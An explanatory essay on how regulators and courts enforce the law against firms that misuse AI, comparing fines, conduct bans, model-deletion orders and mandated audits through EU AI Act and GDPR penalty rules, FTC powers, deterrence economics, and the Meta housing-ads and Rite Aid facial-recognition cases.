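# Bans, Fines, Audits and Corrective Orders: How to Enforce the Law Against Firms That Misuse AI

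## What a regulator can do to a firm that misuses AI

When a company uses, sells or develops artificial intelligence (AI) illegally, regulators and courts can respond in four main ways: fine the company, forbid it to use or sell the technology, order it to repair or delete what it built, or make it submit to an outside audit. Lawmakers created most of these powers for other problems, such as consumer fraud or housing discrimination, and agencies have since applied them to algorithms. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which deals specifically with AI and sets its own fines. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

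"Misuse" here means breaking the law in using, building or selling an AI system. A platform that uses AI to steer housing adverts away from people of some races misuses it, and so does a firm that charges customers for an AI service it cannot deliver. A company whose product critics consider harmful does not misuse AI unless it broke a law.

### Users, sellers and developers

Some offenders only use an AI system that somebody else made. Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain that agreed in 2023 to a five-year ban on facial recognition, had relied on outside suppliers for the technology, as Retail Dive reported. Other firms sell AI systems or services. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other companies. They must pay $930,000 in total to settle charges that they deceived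 customers about an "Active Listening" marketing service, which they sold as AI-powered. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the general-purpose models that other firms build into their products. The FTC subpoenaed both in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), though a subpoena only demands evidence and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

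The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the AI Act's terms for these positions. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than a personal, non-professional purpose. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. So a retailer that hires a contractor to build a system and runs it in its own shops under its own brand can count as a provider without having written any code. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six categories of actor in the Act and how a firm can move between them.

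What counts as a breach of the AI Act can depend on whether a firm provides an AI system or deploys it. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned "nudifiers", systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A design studio that makes lawful pictures with a poorly safeguarded image generator therefore does not break the rule, even if the generator's supplier does.

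### The four remedies

- A conduct ban is an order that forbids one particular firm to use, sell or develop a technology, wholly or for a stated purpose and period. Rite Aid's five years without facial recognition are an example.
- A fine is money that a firm pays to the state as a penalty, whether the statute calls it a fine, a civil penalty or an administrative fine. Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to pay one of $115,054 in 2022 over the way its software distributed housing adverts.
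- A corrective order requires a firm to change a system, delete data or models, notify people or otherwise undo a violation. The FTC made Everalbum, a service to which people uploaded photographs, delete models developed from improperly obtained data. This kind of corrective order goes by the name of model deletion, or "algorithmic disgorgement".
- A mandated audit is a review by an outside assessor that a law, order or settlement requires the firm to undergo. The consultancy Guidehouse carried one out on Meta's repaired advertising system.

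Fines in this sense do not include money that a firm returns to its customers (restitution) or profits that a court makes it give up (disgorgement). This distinction is important in American law.

Meta appears twice in the list because its settlement contained all four remedies. The Justice Department had accused it of letting algorithms use race, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which Facebook users saw housing adverts. Meta agreed to stop using one targeting tool, "Special Ad Audience", for these adverts by the end of 2022, which is a conduct ban for a stated purpose. It also had to build a new system to narrow the gap between the audience an advertiser selected and the people who received the advert. If the department had found the new system inadequate, the agreement would have ended and the lawsuit would have gone ahead.

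Verifying Meta's changes took longer than agreeing to them. The Justice Department and Meta settled on numerical compliance targets only in January 2023, and Guidehouse issued its first report that June, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta had to give Guidehouse regular compliance reports and any information it needed for verification, and a judge would settle disputes over access. The parties chose to measure racial gaps with a statistical method that estimates race from surnames and places of residence. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023).

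### Banning a practice and banning a firm

People use the word "ban" for both the nudifier rule and what happened to Rite Aid, but the two have little in common. The nudifier rule is a general prohibition, which forbids a practice to everyone because the practice itself is unacceptable. Rite Aid received a conduct ban, which stops one offender from doing something its competitors may still do. A conduct ban is justified by the firm's record, so it requires evidence about that firm, and it can end after a few years, whereas a general prohibition normally would not. Both need a further penalty for firms that disobey, which for a general prohibition is usually a fine.

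### What each remedy is for

Deterrence prevents violations by making firms fear the penalty. Specific deterrence affects the firm that was punished, while general deterrence affects other firms that see what happened. Incapacitation prevents violations by taking away the means to commit them, so it works whether or not a firm fears the penalty. The aim of compliance is for the firm's systems and practices to meet the legal requirements.

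A remedy can achieve one of these aims and miss the rest. A penalty of $115,054 had almost no deterrent value for Meta or any company of its size, but the duty to rebuild the system under an outside reviewer could still produce compliance. A very large fine may alarm a whole industry but leave the offending system running. A conduct ban incapacitates the firm for as long as it lasts, provided the firm obeys, but does not by itself prepare the firm to use AI lawfully afterwards. Model deletion removes an unlawful product, and the lost investment might also deter other firms, though how much depends on what the model cost to train and how easily the firm could build another from lawful data.

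Not all regulators rank these aims the same way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021), which oversees the EU's own institutions, says its corrective powers are meant to restore compliance, prevent future violations and foster a culture of data protection, and it does not list punishment as an aim.

### Why authorities choose differently

Much of the variation comes from the powers the law gives each authority. European data-protection authorities have an unusually wide range, and they can often use these powers on AI because so many AI systems run on personal data. Under Article 58 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), an authority can order a firm to make its data processing comply by a set date, have data erased, or ban processing temporarily or permanently. It can fine the firm "in addition to, or instead of" these measures. It can also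 carry out audits, but as its own investigations rather than by requiring the firm to hire an outside assessor. IAPP's *Cease processing orders under the GDPR* observes that an order to stop processing may affect a company as much as the better-known fines, or more.

Article 83 of the European Union's GDPR requires authorities to weigh several factors before they fine a firm, including the gravity and duration of the breach, whether the firm acted intentionally, what it did to limit the damage, what it gained, and whether it obeyed earlier orders on the same subject. Disobeying an order is itself a breach subject to the top tier of fines, so fines also serve to enforce the other remedies.

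The AI Act sets higher maximum fines for the worst conduct. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original text of the Act's penalty article in *Article 99 Penalties*, and the 2026 amendments left the main tiers in place. Percentages in the table are of a firm's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large firm (the higher figure applies) |
|---|---|
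| AI Act: a practice that Article 5 prohibits | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act: most other breaches, including providers' and deployers' duties | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| GDPR: basic principles, individuals' rights, disobeying an order | €20 million or 4% |
| GDPR: organisational duties such as data security | €10 million or 2% |

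For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €700 million, compared with €400 million for the most serious GDPR breach. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two AI Act figures instead of the higher. A start-up with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000 for selling a nudifier. Authorities have wide discretion to set fines below these maximums. Separate provisions cover fines on providers of general-purpose models.

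Part of the middle tier of penalties cannot be used yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. The same regulation gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, a fuller set of remedies over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can order corrective measures, appoint independent auditors and make a firm's promises legally binding. If the firm delays, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

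The FTC works within much tighter limits. Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which covers a great deal of AI misuse, but the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first breach. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *What Can You Buy for $51,744* that running a deceptive advert does not normally expose advertisers to civil penalties, whereas violating an FTC rule or consent order does. According to the FTC's memo on its own powers (2025), the agency ordinarily issues a complaint, the firm settles or contests it before an administrative law judge, and the case may end in a final order. The FTC can then ask a federal court for a civil penalty only if the firm violates that order. It can seek a penalty without first obtaining an order against the firm in some cases, chiefly when the firm knowingly violated a specific FTC rule or knew the agency had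 already condemned the same practice in a litigated case.

The maximum civil penalty is currently $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It did not rise in 2026, presumably because there was no cost-of-living adjustment that year, which is the reason the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) gave for freezing its own penalties. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* notes that each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. A firm that ignored one provision of an order for a year could therefore owe about $19.4 million, which might ruin a small vendor but would have little effect on one of the largest technology companies.

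For years the FTC could avoid the slow procedure when it sought money other than fines. It sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a "permanent injunction", and asked the judge to award restitution or disgorgement as well. This had been its primary means of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). One such case produced a $1.27 billion award against Scott Tucker and his companies for deceptive payday lending. Tucker appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The justices held unanimously that an injunction concerns future conduct and does not carry a power to award money for past conduct. They added that Congress was unlikely to have set conditions on consumer redress in Section 19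 of the Act if the FTC could already get the same money without them. Where no specific rule applies, the FTC must now complete its administrative case and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". It may well be unable to show this about a firm that was merely careless with an AI system.

This defeat alone doesn't explain the FTC's use of bans and deletion orders. The law firm Locke Lord traces model deletion to the FTC's 2019 case, two years before the ruling, over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained consumers' data. The firm suggests that the agency may have been responding to consumer advocates, who thought fines too weak to deter large technology companies. However, an FTC spokesperson did point Retail Dive to the ruling in connection with the Rite Aid settlement, which included no fine, although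 *AMG* took away restitution and disgorgement, not fines. Both explanations could be partly right. An authority's choice of remedy is poor evidence of which remedy works best, because it may have used the only one it had. For example, the Justice Department took $115,054 from Meta because the Fair Housing Act allowed no more.

### Where supporters of the remedies disagree

Few people defend using one remedy for every case. The privacy group EPIC, in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, treats notice to consumers, outside assessments and deletion of data as essential parts of one order. People disagree about which remedy to rely on most, and the answer depends largely on questions of fact.

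People disagree about whether fines change firms' conduct. Supporters expect a penalty tied to turnover to make violations unprofitable for every firm, including those that regulators have no time to inspect. Sceptics reply that rich companies treat fines as a business expense and that some poor or distant ones never pay.

Corrective orders and audits raise a different doubt: whether firms obey, and whether anyone would notice if they did not. Locke Lord already advises companies that build AI to keep legally risky data in separate databases, so that a deletion order would do them less damage. That could count as deterrence, since a careful firm ought to separate risky data, or it could mean that the remedy will lose much of its force once firms have prepared for it.

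A firm might evade a conduct ban on running a technology by buying the results from a vendor, an outside company that supplies an AI system or operates it on the firm's behalf. The size of this risk depends on how the authority words the order and on whether it can find out what the vendor does.

The hardest disagreement is over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, as reported in Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. People who agree about Rite Aid can still disagree about whether a court could supervise such an order, and whether any fine would be large enough to work instead.

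## The case for fines

The argument for relying mainly on fines comes from economics. It assumes that a firm breaks the law, as it does most other things, because it expects to benefit. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham reasoned this way about punishment in the eighteenth century. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model and revived a subject that economists had mostly neglected since Bentham. The economist Gary Becker argued that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. This claim is contentious when applied to murderers but more plausible for companies, many of which employ people to work out costs and benefits.

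Let p be the probability that an authority detects a violation and fines the firm for it, F the size of the fine, and G the firm's gain from the violation. The threat of a fine deters the firm if

p × F > G

The expected fine is the average a firm would pay if it took the same risk many times. If a firm has a one-in-four chance of being fined €1 million, its expected fine is €250,000. That deters a violation worth €200,000 to the firm but not one worth €300,000.

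This condition gives the smallest fine that would stop a particular violation. Economists usually aim instead to make the firm bear the full cost of its conduct. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (2005), sets the best fine, for a given probability of detection p, at the harm divided by p. If a violation costs other people €4 million and authorities punish one in five such violations, the fine should be €20 million. The expected fine is then €4 million, so the firm goes ahead only if it gains more than other people lose. The fine should also cover any cost to the authority of imposing it.

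A fine of this size does not stop every violation, and economists do not intend it to. If carting away a factory's waste would cost more than the pollution would cost its neighbours, then under the theory the factory should pollute and pay the fine. Whether this is acceptable for AI depends on the rule. Few people would want a seller of nudifiers to stay in business because it earns more than its victims lose. Polinsky and Shavell note that if society gives no weight to the offender's gain, it will want stronger and possibly complete deterrence. For practices that a legislature has prohibited outright, the fine therefore has to exceed G divided by p, even where the harm is smaller than the gain.

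### A worked example

Suppose a company could gain €10 million from an unlawful use of AI, and authorities punish one such use in ten. If the fine is €50 million, the expected fine is only €5 million, so the company still gains on average by breaking the law. To make the violation unprofitable on average, the fine has to exceed €100 million.

The AI Act's maximum fines are too low to deter a mid-sized company from a violation that earns it €10 million if it has only a one-in-ten chance of being punished. Authorities can fine a company with a turnover of €500 million at most €35 million (7%) for a practice that Article 5 prohibits. The expected fine is therefore €3.5 million, which leaves the company €6.5 million ahead. The maximum fine deters it only if the chance of punishment is above about 29% (10 divided by 35). For most other breaches of the Act, the maximum is €15 million, so authorities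 would have to punish more than two violations in three.

The table repeats the calculation for companies of other sizes, again with a gain of €10 million.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine for a prohibited practice | p must exceed | Maximum fine for most other breaches | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million (small firm) | €1.4 million | no p is enough | €0.6 million | no p is enough |
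| €500 million | €35 million | 29% | €15 million | 67% |
| €2 billion | €140 million | 7% | €60 million | 17% |
| €10 billion | €700 million | 1.4% | €300 million | 3.3% |

The bottom rows probably make the law look stronger than it is. They hold the gain at €10 million, but a bigger company usually gains more from the same practice because it has more customers. If the gain is always 2% of turnover, as in the €500 million case, the threshold for a prohibited practice stays at 29% however large the company is.

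These thresholds apply to a firm that cares only about average outcomes. A more cautious firm would give up the violation at a lower probability, and lawsuits or lost customers add to the cost of getting caught. But F in the formula is the fine the firm expects, which may be well below the ceiling.

### Why supporters prefer money

Fines use few resources. Becker compared them with prison, which takes up guards, buildings and the prisoner's time, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should use fines as fully as possible before it adds imprisonment. They were writing about individuals, but similar reasoning applies to firms. A conduct ban can leave a useful system idle, and a corrective order can occupy engineers and reviewers for years, as Meta's did. A fine takes some legal work to collect, but none after it is paid.

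A fine also leaves the choice of remedy to the firm, which usually knows more about its own business than the regulator does. Becker's best illustration comes from competition law, where American authorities often only ordered firms to stop an objectionable practice. He would have replaced these orders with fines equal to the harm, so that the authority would not have to decide in advance whether a restraint of trade did more harm than good. If restraints did as much damage as most economists thought, firms would drop them without an order, because the fine would exceed the gain. If critics such as Joseph Schumpeter were right that some restraints do more good than harm, firms would continue those and compensate society for the harm.

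The same argument applies to facial recognition in shops. To ban a chain from using it, a regulator has to judge that none of the chain's possible uses is worth keeping. If the regulator instead fines the chain for each false accusation, it has to put a value on the accusation, which is hard, but it can leave the other decisions to the chain. The chain knows its error rates and its losses from theft. It can retrain the system, confine it to a few shops or switch it off without an official inside the company to approve the choice, and lawful uses can continue.

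This advantage is largest under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Much AI and data-protection law instead penalises a firm for failing to meet a duty. Somebody then has to write the duty and check whether the firm met it, and the firm has no financial reason to do more than the text requires. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a pollution rule that requires a factory to install a scrubber. Inspectors can easily see whether the scrubber is there but not whether anyone cleans it, so the factory has too little reason to clean it. A duty to test an AI system for bias has the same weakness if inspectors can verify only that a test took place. Becker's argument therefore only partly supports the fines in the AI Act.

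Fines are also easy to adjust to the severity of an offence. If dumping one gallon of waste brings an expected fine of $100 and dumping five brings $500, a polluter who is going to dump anyway still has a reason to dump less. Economists call this marginal deterrence. In AI cases, it is a reason to increase fines with the number of people affected and to avoid imposing the maximum for every breach, since a firm that already faces the maximum would not be fined more for doing further harm.

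### Gains and harms that are hard to measure

A fine based on harm requires an estimate of the harm, which is hard to make when software wrongly rejects a job application or a company copies a photograph into a face database without permission. Becker, responding to this objection about antitrust fines, argued that civil courts already put figures on personal injuries, roughly but tolerably, and that the margin of error would shrink with experience. He added that the existing policy also required difficult judgments. This last point seems the strongest, because an authority that chooses a five-year ban over a two-year ban is also guessing how much harm the firm would do, and it doesn't have to explain how it reached its estimate.

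European legislators dealt with unknown gains by tying maximum fines to turnover. Economists have long disagreed about such rules. Bentham wanted fines in proportion to the offender's fortune, while Becker thought they should depend on the harm, not on who caused it. In the deterrence formula, turnover matters only as a rough stand-in for G. It is a reasonable stand-in for an established company whose unlawful practice involves most of its business, but a poor one for a young AI company that has almost no revenue and becomes far more valuable to investors by training a model on data it had no right to use.

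Another reply is to take away the profits as well as imposing a fine. Recovering profits alone cannot deter a firm that expects to escape most of the time. A company that must hand back €10 million one time in ten, and keeps it the other nine, is no worse off for having tried. Adding recovery to a fine does help. In the worked example, it would raise the loss for an offender that is caught from €35 million to €45 million and lower the threshold from 29% to about 22%.

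This approach only works if the authority has the power to recover profits, and the FTC has had no quick way to do so in federal court since *AMG*. The approach also misses profits that the firm has not yet made. A firm that keeps an unlawfully built model also keeps the model's future earnings, so the authority has to either forecast those earnings or order the firm to delete the model.

### Managers who gain while shareholders pay

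The formula treats the firm as one decision-maker. In practice, a manager may collect a bonus for launching an unlawful product, while the shareholders pay the fine several years later, when the manager may have left.

Economists generally want the state to fine the company anyway. A company that faces the right fine has reason to supervise its staff and to write contracts that penalise violations, and it knows better than the state whom to watch. Most employees also could not pay a fine that matched the harm. Polinsky and Shavell explain that if the state fined only the employee, the employee and company together would escape whatever part the employee couldn't pay.

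They accept that this has limits. For some violations, a company's power to cut an employee's pay or dismiss them is not enough. In bid-rigging, for example, a firm may be unable to stop its staff however hard it tries. In such cases they see value in personal criminal liability, including prison, even if the company could pay the whole fine.

Clawback of pay, a milder measure that makes managers return bonuses earned through a violation, has the same defect as recovery of profits. A manager who receives €500,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of having to return it can expect, on average, to lose €50,000 and keep the rest. Clawback therefore needs either an additional personal penalty or a much higher chance of detection.

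A company can get around a personal fine by agreeing to reimburse the manager. Polinsky and Shavell point out that employer and employee can often undo the state's division of a fine between them in this way. The law probably has to forbid reimbursement for personal fines to be effective. Prison sentences and disqualification from management are harder to shift to the company because nobody can serve them for someone else, but an authority that can only fine companies cannot impose either.

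Fining the company can also discourage it from looking for violations. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on firms that avoid monitoring their employees because whatever they discover and report could make them liable. A company may likewise avoid testing its hiring software for discrimination because the results could be the best evidence against it.

### Violations that nobody notices

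Private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them. People rejected by an algorithm for a job or a flat may not know that an algorithm was involved, so p could be low for many kinds of AI misuse.

When p is low, the economic answer is to raise F. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this principle to the money that courts award to victims. They argue that a court should ordinarily award more than the harm if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They think real penalties are often too low. Their 2005 survey cites a 1989 estimate by the economist Mark Cohen that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm. That figure is old, and it excludes restitution, civil penalties and private suits, so the true shortfall was presumably smaller.

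Some scholars doubt that such multiples are necessary. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that dividing by p is almost never the only way to reach optimal deterrence and that the alternatives often involve smaller sums. Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* compared American states with and without punitive damages and found that these high awards had no significant deterrent effect.

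The principle is hard to apply. A regulator can count the violations it punished but not the ones it missed, so it can only guess at p. Firms are guessing too, and Polinsky and Shavell stress that their behaviour depends on the probability they perceive, which may take years to adjust when enforcement changes. Very large penalties can also lower p by making juries reluctant to convict or leading offenders to spend more on concealment.

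Mistakes by courts raise the necessary fine further. Wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence, and so do wrongful convictions, because a firm that may be fined anyway gains less by obeying the law. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the two error rates add up. If courts wrongly clear 20% of the guilty firms that come before them and wrongly punish 10% of the innocent ones, deterrence falls by 30%, and the €100 million fine in the worked example has to rise to about €143 million. Such errors seem likely in AI cases, because a gap between racial groups in a system's outputs can have lawful or unlawful causes.

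Once a fine reaches its legal ceiling, only a higher p can add deterrence. Rewards for whistleblowers are the most promising way to raise it. If they raised the chance of punishment from 10% to 30%, the expected fine in the example would rise from €3.5 million to €10.5 million, just above the gain. Polinsky and Shavell worry that rewards open to everyone would lead too many people to hunt for the same violations. This is less of a concern with employees, who often know about the violation already. Rewards could still tempt someone to accuse an innocent firm. So although fines may not require an authority to supervise a firm's choices, it needs the power to demand documents and examine systems to tell good tips from bad ones.

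Enforcement costs less if firms that report themselves get a lower fine. Suppose the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%. Staying silent then costs an offender $100 on average, so lowering the fine to $99 for those who confess gives them a reason to come forward and barely reduces deterrence. The authority saves the cost of an investigation and may be able to limit the damage early. But the chance of detection matters as much for the discount as for the fine. A firm that thinks it has a 1% chance of getting caught will not pay $99 to avoid an expected fine of $10.

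### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay a fine or authorities cannot collect it, so a larger fine adds no deterrence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000. In the deterrence formula, F becomes the fine or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. Such a firm takes too little care and enters risky businesses it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable party with few enough assets takes no care.

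Fines deter less when companies can't pay them in full, as may be the case for small AI vendors. They also deter less when they can't be collected from foreign companies without assets in the country that fines them. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has left European fines unpaid. A legal cap of €35 million limits deterrence just as much as being unable to pay more than that amount, even if the company could afford a higher fine.

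One partial solution is to fine risky conduct before it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters its use as well as a $10 million fine after a spill, and the owner is much more likely to be able to pay it. The AI Act's fines for breaching safety duties can work the same way, but inspectors have to find the violations before they cause harm.

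Compulsory insurance is the best-known remedy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is only $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium alone is $5,000, which discourages the activity unless it is worth the money. An insurer that can observe how careful its customers are can also charge careful ones less. If it can't, insurance may make things worse, because customers pay the same premium however careful they are and have less to lose from an accident.

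Insurers would therefore need a way to tell a well-tested AI system from a badly tested one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees potential for this among frontier developers, but only if governments design the insurance mandate carefully. A more basic problem for the case for fines is that liability insurance pays victims, and, as Shavell notes, firms cannot buy it against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. Compulsory insurance can restore the deterrent effect of lawsuits, but it does not enable a judgment-proof firm to pay the state.

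A minimum-assets rule helps fines work by keeping out firms that have too little to lose, but it can also keep out capable firms. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would gladly pay for the expected damage and might run the plant safely. In AI, such a rule could exclude a competent start-up. Where a judgment-proof firm has a rich parent company, the law can make the parent liable instead. This works only if the courts can reach the parent, and it works best if the parent can control its subsidiary's conduct.

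Insurance and asset requirements work only if an authority can stop firms that don't meet them from operating. If the only penalty for operating without insurance is another fine, a firm that could not pay the original fine has no reason to fear the new one. Stopping a firm from operating is incapacitation, and Polinsky and Shavell give the example of businesses that lose the right to operate in certain fields. Incapacitation can be worthwhile even when no affordable penalty would deter the offender, provided that the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) shows that the best policy may be to ban judgment-proof individuals from an activity completely when they can influence how severe an accident is.

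## The case for banning a use of AI

People who prefer bans object to letting a company break the law as long as it pays. Under Becker's scheme, a shop chain that earns more from facial recognition than it pays in fines for false accusations should keep using it. If its staff wrongly searched a customer, the customer could fairly say that the chain had bought permission to do so. A ban removes that option. It can also stop the harm immediately, and the regulator does not have to put a monetary value on the harm a wrongful search does to the customer.

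The harm done by misused AI can be very hard to value in money. In his *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) on the Rite Aid case, Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, described an 11-year-old girl whom an employee stopped and searched because of a false facial recognition match. Her mother reported missing work because the girl was so distraught. A court could easily value the mother's lost wages but not the harm to the girl. Bedoya also saw a strong argument that some decisions should not be automated at all. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, wants an outright ban on face surveillance by companies and governments. EPIC's director of litigation, John Davisson, hoped the Rite Aid case would start a trend, according to EPIC's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* (2023).

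### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter gave this objection a theoretical basis in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), which the magazine *Regulation* summarised in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985). He defined a price as money paid for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. Cooter thought economists tended to see all law as a set of prices, and so overlooked that some conduct should not be allowed at any price.

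When an activity has a price, doing slightly more of it costs slightly more, so people weigh costs against benefits and respond to small changes in the price. With a sanction, the cost jumps at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. Most people stay on the lawful side, and they respond little to a moderate increase in the penalty or in the frequency of enforcement, but much more if lawmakers move the line.

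Cooter advises lawmakers to set a price on an activity if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best overall. If they know what conduct is right but can't measure the harm, Cooter advises them to forbid all other conduct and impose a sanction for it. Sexual images made without consent fit the second description well, since the right number is zero and nobody can say how much one image harms its victim. Facial recognition in shops fits less clearly, because people disagree about whether the right amount is zero.

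Cooter's theory supports forbidding some practices, but it does not show that a ban is better than a fine, because a fine can be a sanction. Many AI fines already are sanctions by his criteria. A price depends only on the harm, whereas a sanction often depends on the offender's state of mind, and European authorities have to consider intent when they set a GDPR fine. But the jump in cost that a sanction creates disappears if a firm expects to pay less than it gains. A company that gains €10 million and expects to lose €3.5 million on average is in effect paying a price.

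Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three ways to protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone else may take it without the holder's consent if they pay a value that an official body sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it. All three can apply to the same house. A buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government can take the house for public use at an official valuation, and an owner who is drunk cannot validly sell it.

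Calabresi and Melamed used this framework to explain why the law does not simply charge thieves the value of what they steal. One reason is that thieves often escape, but Calabresi and Melamed thought the penalty should exceed the value even if the police caught every thief. An official valuation is only an estimate, so a thief's willingness to pay it does not show that the thief values the object more than its owner does. If thieves paid only the valuation, they could turn any property rule into a liability rule at will. To prevent this, the penalty has to include an extra amount, which Calabresi and Melamed called an "undefinable kicker".

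They accepted liability rules for car accidents because drivers do not know in advance whom they will hit and so cannot negotiate. Thieves, by contrast, know whose property they are taking and could have offered to buy it.

Someone who uses AI to make a sexual image of a classmate is like the thief. A shop that wrongly accuses a customer is more like the driver, since it does not know whom its software will misidentify. If customers only have a right not to be falsely accused, a charge for each mistake may be enough. But if they also have a right not to have their faces scanned without consent, the shop knowingly violates it every time somebody walks in, and the case for a ban is much stronger. Much of the dispute over facial recognition is probably about which of these rights people have.

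### Rite Aid

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops from at least October 2012 to July 2020, according to the FTC complaint that Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* summarises. The company wanted to spot people it had previously suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid worked with two companies to build a database with tens of thousands of images. Many were of poor quality and came from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. When the software matched a customer to one of these images, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

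The system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers with people who had been added to the database because of incidents thousands of miles away. Bedoya described one case in which employees called the police on a Black customer after an alert based on an image of what someone later called "a white lady with blonde hair". False matches were more likely in shops in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

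The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before deploying it, or asked either vendor whether anyone else had tested it. Rite Aid trained employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible". A company presentation about expanding the programme identified only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied any of these allegations when it settled. In a statement that Retail Dive reported, the company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. It said it had stopped using the system three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began.

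A federal judge signed the settlement in February 2024. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in any shop, pharmacy or online retail platform for five years, "whether directly or through an intermediary". It makes exceptions for checking employees' identities and for medical care, if the people concerned give express consent. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected, and any models derived from them, within 45 days.

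The FTC did not treat facial recognition in shops as wrong in itself. Rite Aid could have used it again after five years, under rules that applied to its other biometric surveillance from the start. It would have had to test a system under realistic conditions before using it and every year afterwards, and check whether errors were more common for some groups, such as older people or people of one race. It would have had to tell customers when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match. It could not have used a system without good scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate.

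The settlement included no fine, although the FTC had also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order, and such a violation can lead to a civil penalty. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, so a penalty would probably have competed with its creditors' claims. The court order specified that it created no contingent liability and did not prevent the company from distributing all its assets. A ban on facial recognition took no money from the creditors, so it may have been easier for everyone to accept.

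Rite Aid came out of bankruptcy in September 2024 but filed again in May 2025 (WHYY, *Rite Aid returns to bankruptcy protection*). It then sold pharmacy assets from more than 1,000 stores to competitors (Retail TouchPoints, *Bankrupt Rite Aid Closes Last of its Brick-and-Mortar Stores*, 2025). Its last 89 stores had closed by early October 2025 (Bacon, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*, 2025). The closures seem to have had nothing to do with the ban, since the company had more than $2 billion in debt.

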